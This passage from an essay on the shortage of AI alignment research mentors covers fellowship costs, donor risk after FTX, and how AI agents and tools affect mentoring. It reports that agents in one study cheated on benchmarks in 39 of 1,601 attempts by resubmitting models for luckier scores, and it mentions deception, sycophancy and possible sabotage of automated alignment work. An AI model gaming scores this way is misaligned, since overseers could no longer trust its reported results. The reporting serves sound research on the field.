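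Academics and senior engineers could add capacity for longer, since there are far more of them than alignment researchers. A professor who moves part of a lab into alignment already knows how to supervise and may have several students. An experienced engineer can teach fellows to write reliable code and run experiments, which are skills with quick feedback. But both may not know which alignment problems are worth working on. They could learn this partly by co-mentoring with someone who does, though this would take up that person's time at first.

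There is little evidence on how well this works. In 2023, about 10% of MATS fellows were postdoctoral researchers. *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns* says that the programme wanted more of them but relied on other people in AI safety to advertise to senior researchers, and that they did not seem to be doing this well enough. To attract senior people, a programme may also need to offer something other than a place as a fellow. A professor with a family and a research group is unlikely to move to Berkeley for three months on a student stipend, but might accept a funded sabbatical or a grant for two PhD students with an alignment researcher as their second supervisor.

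New research leads are the slowest remedy, because they need time to develop their own agendas. Kidd has also written that producing a researcher takes a long time and that many drop out. But the faster remedies mostly give a one-time increase in capacity, because they use people who are already trained. In the model, lasting growth depends on how many fellows become good mentors, how soon they do so and how many stay. A programme that spent all its extra mentor time on larger cohorts in 2027 might therefore have fewer good mentors in 2031 than one that spent some of it on a second year for its most promising fellows.

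### Building before the money arrives

The long delay is an argument for starting before donors commit. Jeff Kaufman, who directs the biosecurity project SecureBio Detection, reasoned in December 2025 that if a lot of money was going to reach the charities he cared about the next year, his own donations would do more good if he made them before then. (Transformer describes his argument and the discussion it started.) The argument is stronger for mentors than for most things charities buy, because a large donor who arrives in 2028 can't fund training that needed to start in 2024.

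The main argument for waiting is the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the biggest donors to effective altruism and later went to prison for fraud. The FTX Foundation's Future Fund had promised grants to non-profits in AI safety and other fields, and many recipients planned around the money. Some people left secure jobs to start new organisations. Within months, those promises were worthless, and some groups had to return grants they had already received. Funding for AI safety fell back towards its earlier level while more people needed it, so projects had to meet a higher standard to get any.

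Fellowships could repeat this mistake on a larger scale, because each place leads to further spending. At winter 2027 rates and the lower compute budget, 100 fellows would cost about $4.3 million in stipends and computing. If 75 of them continued for six months, the extension would add about $7.1 million, at monthly rates of $7,680 per fellow for living costs and $8,000 for computing. Admitting 100 extra fellows would therefore commit a programme to about $11.4 million before housing and staff, and the fellows would then need jobs. If the donations failed to arrive halfway through, fellows who had given up something else to take part would be the most affected.

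At c = 15%, those 100 fellows would eventually yield 15 mentors, at about $760,000 each. Most of the other 85 would presumably do useful research, but fellowship places still seem an expensive way to get mentors unless the programme is good at picking and keeping people who will become mentors.

Anthropic differs from FTX. It sells a product and had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to WGCU. Kaufman points out that even if the AI industry collapsed, nobody could claw back donations of shares that employees had earned legitimately. Non-profits that have been paid can therefore spend the money with little fear of having to return it.

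Expected donations are less secure. The Nasdaq, where Anthropic trades, fell by more than 11% between early October and the company's listing. Donors can also change their minds, prefer other causes or take decades to give. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier ones. Much of the money may also sit in donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that let donors take the tax benefit now and choose the recipients later.

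Having several donors protects a programme less if they all own shares in the same company. Coefficient Giving's main funders, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, were early investors in Anthropic and moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025, as KSL reports. Moskovitz also has a fortune from Facebook, so Coefficient wouldn't run out of money if Anthropic's shares fell. But if Coefficient and ten Anthropic employees fund the same programme, they could still all cut their giving in the same year.

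It seems sensible to start early on the steps that take longest and cost least to reverse. A programme can list mentors who have agreed to take fellows if it gets funding, invite experienced fellows to co-mentor, and hire a few research managers on fixed contracts. Twenty managers on three-month contracts at the bottom of MATS's Berkeley range would cost about $650,000 in pay, compared with $2.6 million for a year. Good managers would be useful even if the programme never grew, since they also help existing fellows.

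The case for training more research leads early is similar, but the risk is greater. Someone who has learned to supervise alignment research keeps that ability if a donor withdraws, and could still join an AI company, a university or a government institute. But they would be much worse off if they had spent two years preparing for a job at a non-profit that was never founded. Programmes can reduce this risk by training a modest number of people now, with money they already hold, and telling them which later funding is hoped for but not committed.

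Programmes can wait to add fellowship places until they have received the money. If employees make their first large gifts in summer 2027, a programme with mentors and managers ready could admit more fellows that autumn or the following January. By waiting, it would miss one or two larger cohorts, which is a small loss compared with the four years it may take to train a mentor.

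## Whether AI tools ease or tighten the shortage

A newcomer who starts training in 2027 may not be ready to mentor until 2031, and AI tools will probably change alignment research a good deal before then. People disagree about how this will affect the shortage. AI agents can write code and run experiments for hours with little help. Optimists expect them to do much of the work that juniors did and answer the questions juniors used to ask, so that each newcomer needs less senior time. Pessimists expect agents mainly to produce more work for someone with good judgement to check, which would make senior time scarcer.

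AI tools can ease and tighten the shortage at the same time. In the earlier example, 100 mentors who gave three hours a week could support 200 trainees at 90 minutes each. If AI tools answered questions that took up 20 of those minutes, the same mentors could support 257 trainees. If the trainees' agents also produced extra results that took mentors 30 minutes per trainee to check, the number would fall to 180.

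### Why employers expect to want fewer juniors

Employers that MATS interviewed in late 2025 said senior engineers used AI tools far more effectively than junior ones, which is a reason to think the tools will tighten the shortage. An experienced engineer notices when an agent has designed a program badly and tells it how to fix the design, while a junior often accepts the code and builds on it until someone has to rewrite all of it. Some teams at leading AI companies said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years.

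These employers expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years (between late 2027 and late 2030). They thought research taste, strategic judgement and the ability to direct AI systems would matter more. According to a reply under the write-up, AI companies still wanted Iterators, or strong experimenters, but admitted that AI would largely replace Iterators' skills within a few years. At a minimum, the companies were looking for Iterators with "extreme research taste".

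Later evidence partly contradicts the claim about seniors and juniors. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026 and counted their pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for approval. After adopting AI tools, developers in the most junior tier submitted about 27% more and senior engineers about 42% more, but the differences between engineering tiers weren't statistically significant. Juniors seem to get more done with AI too. The employers could still be right about quality, because a count of pull requests doesn't show whether the code is well designed.

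### Research with a score and research without one

Agents already do some alignment research well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known failures of language models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about 30 minutes, and used the scores on three to five benchmarks to decide what to try next. The best methods reduced all ten failures, and also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

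For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their proposals covered seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have done well by luck.

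Chen and colleagues also ran a test in the same study that is more relevant to mentoring. They started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two sets did about equally well. On problems like these, an agent seems to gain little from the kind of starting direction a mentor gives a fellow. But most of the researchers were probably less experienced than a typical mentor, and they gave one idea at the start instead of weekly advice.

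The agents also cost less, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 an hour for the researchers. At $4 an hour, the 480 hours a MATS fellow works in 12 weeks would cost $1,920, a tenth of her stipend, not counting compute for the experiments. A mentor who mainly wants someone to run experiments on a well-measured problem now has less reason to take a fellow. Somebody still has to build the benchmarks and catch agents that cheat. Agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try for a luckier score. A junior researcher can do some of this work; Chen did the study as an Anthropic fellow.

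Agents do much worse when there is no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They gave each question to an agent, also running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of AI usage and extra computing for experiments. The papers' original authors graded the results and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

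The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the original authors' early ideas, but their judgement was poor. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours because of small, weak tests. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, they added caveats instead of rethinking the project. The system's built-in review tool never recommended acceptance, yet neither agent started again, and both left more than half of their AI budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw much the same failures.

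These agents coded very well but lacked research taste, much like a new fellow who badly needs a mentor. They also worked so fast that an hour of mentoring a week looked inadequate. A mentor could have met a fellow on Monday and returned the next week to a finished paper built on a mistake from the first afternoon. Either the mentor has to check in more often or the fellow has to catch such mistakes herself. The agents therefore raise the value of fellows who can catch them and lower the value of those who can only code.

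Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions. Some members of the core team also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The team plans to repeat the test with newer models, which may do better.

The same model succeeded in one study and failed in the other, probably in large part because agents in the first study could learn from a benchmark within an hour or so whether an idea had worked. Newcomers also need mentors most for decisions where feedback is slow, so agents seem to have saved mentors little time on those decisions so far.

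### Checking what agents produce

At the software company that He and colleagues studied, output grew faster than the number of people who could check it. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told engineers to double their output with AI within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. Total pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load had doubled.

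| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period. As the number of pull requests grew, reviewers approved more of them without comment, and the company sent much of the rest to automated reviewers. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by the end of the period, and the number with no written human comment quadrupled from about 61 to about 245.

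Code quality didn't obviously decline. The share of changes that developers later undid fell slightly, and fixes didn't become unusually common after AI-written changes. But these measures can miss problems that build up slowly. The study also covers only one company, which was unusually keen on AI, and it didn't assign the tools at random. After allowing for company-wide trends, He and colleagues attribute a roughly 1.5-fold gain to the tools, rather than the full doubling.

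A mentor whose fellows produce twice as many results would similarly have to spend more time or read less carefully. Reading less carefully is riskier in alignment research than in most software development, because a faulty argument that a model is safe may convince everyone, while users often see a faulty program fail. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that many alignment tasks are vague and hard to supervise, so automated research could contain systematic errors that both people and agents overlook, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. If they are right, each hour an agent spends on such tasks increases the need for experienced judgement.

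AI companies are already supervising agents on a large scale. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research staff were using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work by mid-August. Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If a researcher's agents finished three such tasks a day, she would have to step in at least once or twice a day on average.

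OpenAI doesn't report how long these interventions take or how senior the people making them are. If juniors can make corrections such as telling an agent it has used the wrong dataset, supervising agents could be a good first job and take little of mentors' time. But juniors would often have to ask someone else if most interventions need the judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found missing. OpenAI's figures are preliminary and come from its own measurements, in which an AI system judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

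### Questions that juniors no longer ask

OpenAI's report also contains some of the best evidence that AI tools ease the shortage. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers with their experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main channels for technical help.

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. It found that Claude had become the first place they took questions they used to ask colleagues. One interviewee said, "More junior people don't come to me with questions as often."

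AI tools that answer juniors' questions probably save mentors in a fellowship less time than they seem to, because research managers already deal with many routine problems. They may save more time for senior staff at employers, who answer questions all day. But a junior who asks why a program crashed sometimes reveals that she has misunderstood the whole experiment, and a senior colleague who never hears the question can't correct her. Some of Anthropic's staff said they now had fewer chances to mentor or work with others.

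### AI as a mentor

A few researchers have tried to automate mentoring. Kumar, Trehan and Chopra (2026) built METIS, an AI mentor meant to take undergraduates from a first idea to a conference paper. It searches papers and research guides, checks methods, and adjusts its advice to the student's stage. Three other AI models judged its answers to 90 typical questions against those of ordinary chatbots. Excluding ties, they rated METIS above Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 71% of comparisons and above GPT-5 in 54%.

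METIS improved on the chatbots most when students already had a draft, and only modestly when they were still looking for an idea, which is when they most need a mentor. Fifty people who tried METIS rated its helpfulness at 4.2 out of 5 on average, and 90% said they would use it again. Kumar and colleagues didn't compare it with a human mentor or measure what students learned, so their study can't show how much mentoring time such a tool would save.

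The evidence is better on AI systems that review finished papers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature and its sister journals. Three AI reviewers together picked out 83% of the parts of a paper that human reviewers criticised, but made the same criticism only 46% of the time. Of the points that only the AI reviewers raised, 82% were correct. The AI reviewers also repeated one another far more than human reviewers did, so a second AI opinion adds less than a second human one.

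The AI conference AAAI-26 tried out AI reviews alongside human ones. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), 54% of the researchers surveyed found the AI reviews useful, but 49% said the reviews missed points that a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said an AI review had changed their view of a paper.

A fellow could use such a tool before each meeting, fix the obvious faults, and bring the remaining criticisms to her mentor. The mentor would then mainly have to say which of them matter, which is harder than it sounds. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers found many of the flaws that the experts found, but they listed the fatal ones among minor complaints, and the agents gave them all similar weight. An inexperienced fellow might easily do the same.

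### Learning research taste without junior work

If agents take over execution, juniors may lose the work they used to learn from. Someone who has run a hundred experiments by hand has a feel for when a result is too good to be true. Anthropic's staff worried about losing the skills to write and criticise code. A security engineer there described one of Claude's suggestions as "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a talented junior might propose. The engineer had enough experience to see the danger, but a junior who had always relied on Claude might not.

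So far this is more a worry than a finding. de Freitas, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *A Grey Literature Review of Graduate Students' Research Practices and Skills*, leave to future work the question of whether heavy use of AI changes how students acquire and retain research skills. *Large language models are not the problem* (2026) argues that PhD training was already getting worse because supervisors took on too many students, partly to produce more papers, and could hand any passing idea to one of them. If supervisors gave those ideas to AI agents instead, they might take fewer students and teach them better.

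Agents might help people develop research taste faster by giving them quicker feedback. The agents in Chen's study tried about 150 methods for each failure, and described every method in a short paper before they knew the result. A fellow could read 20 of these papers, predict which methods would work, and check her answers the same afternoon. She would get more practice at judging methods than most researchers get in a year, with hardly any help from a mentor. This only works for problems with a reliable score, so she would still have to wait months to learn whether a question was worth asking.

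Agents could also let her finish three small projects in a fellowship instead of one. She would see three sets of choices and their consequences, but her mentor would have three projects to discuss. The employers MATS interviewed had other suggestions, including practice in large shared codebases, where fellows would have to understand and improve programs they hadn't written. They also wanted fellows to learn more about how AI might develop and which research would address which dangers. This knowledge would help a fellow decide what her agents should work on.

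MATS gives each autumn 2026 fellow $8,000 a month for computing, which at $4 an hour would pay for 2,000 hours of agent work. A fellow works about 170 hours a month, so even after spending some of the money on experiments, she could direct several agents at once. That might make mentors more willing to take fellows, since each would bring more help, or less willing, if they have to check all the work or would rather direct the agents themselves.

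Employers have less reason than fellowships to solve the training problem. An organisation that uses agents instead of hiring a junior saves money and supervision time now, while the whole field bears the loss of a possible mentor in 2031. In the earlier growth model, the number of mentors stops growing if the share of fellows who become mentors drops from 15% to 5%. Fewer junior jobs could cause such a drop even if fellowships stayed full.

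The loss would matter less if AI systems could soon both judge research and carry it out. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about three years before most of the 2027 fellows would be ready to mentor. If such a system had good research taste, the field might need far fewer human mentors by 2031. If it could only carry out projects that people had chosen, the field would have much more research to direct and check than it does now, and would need more people who had learned how.
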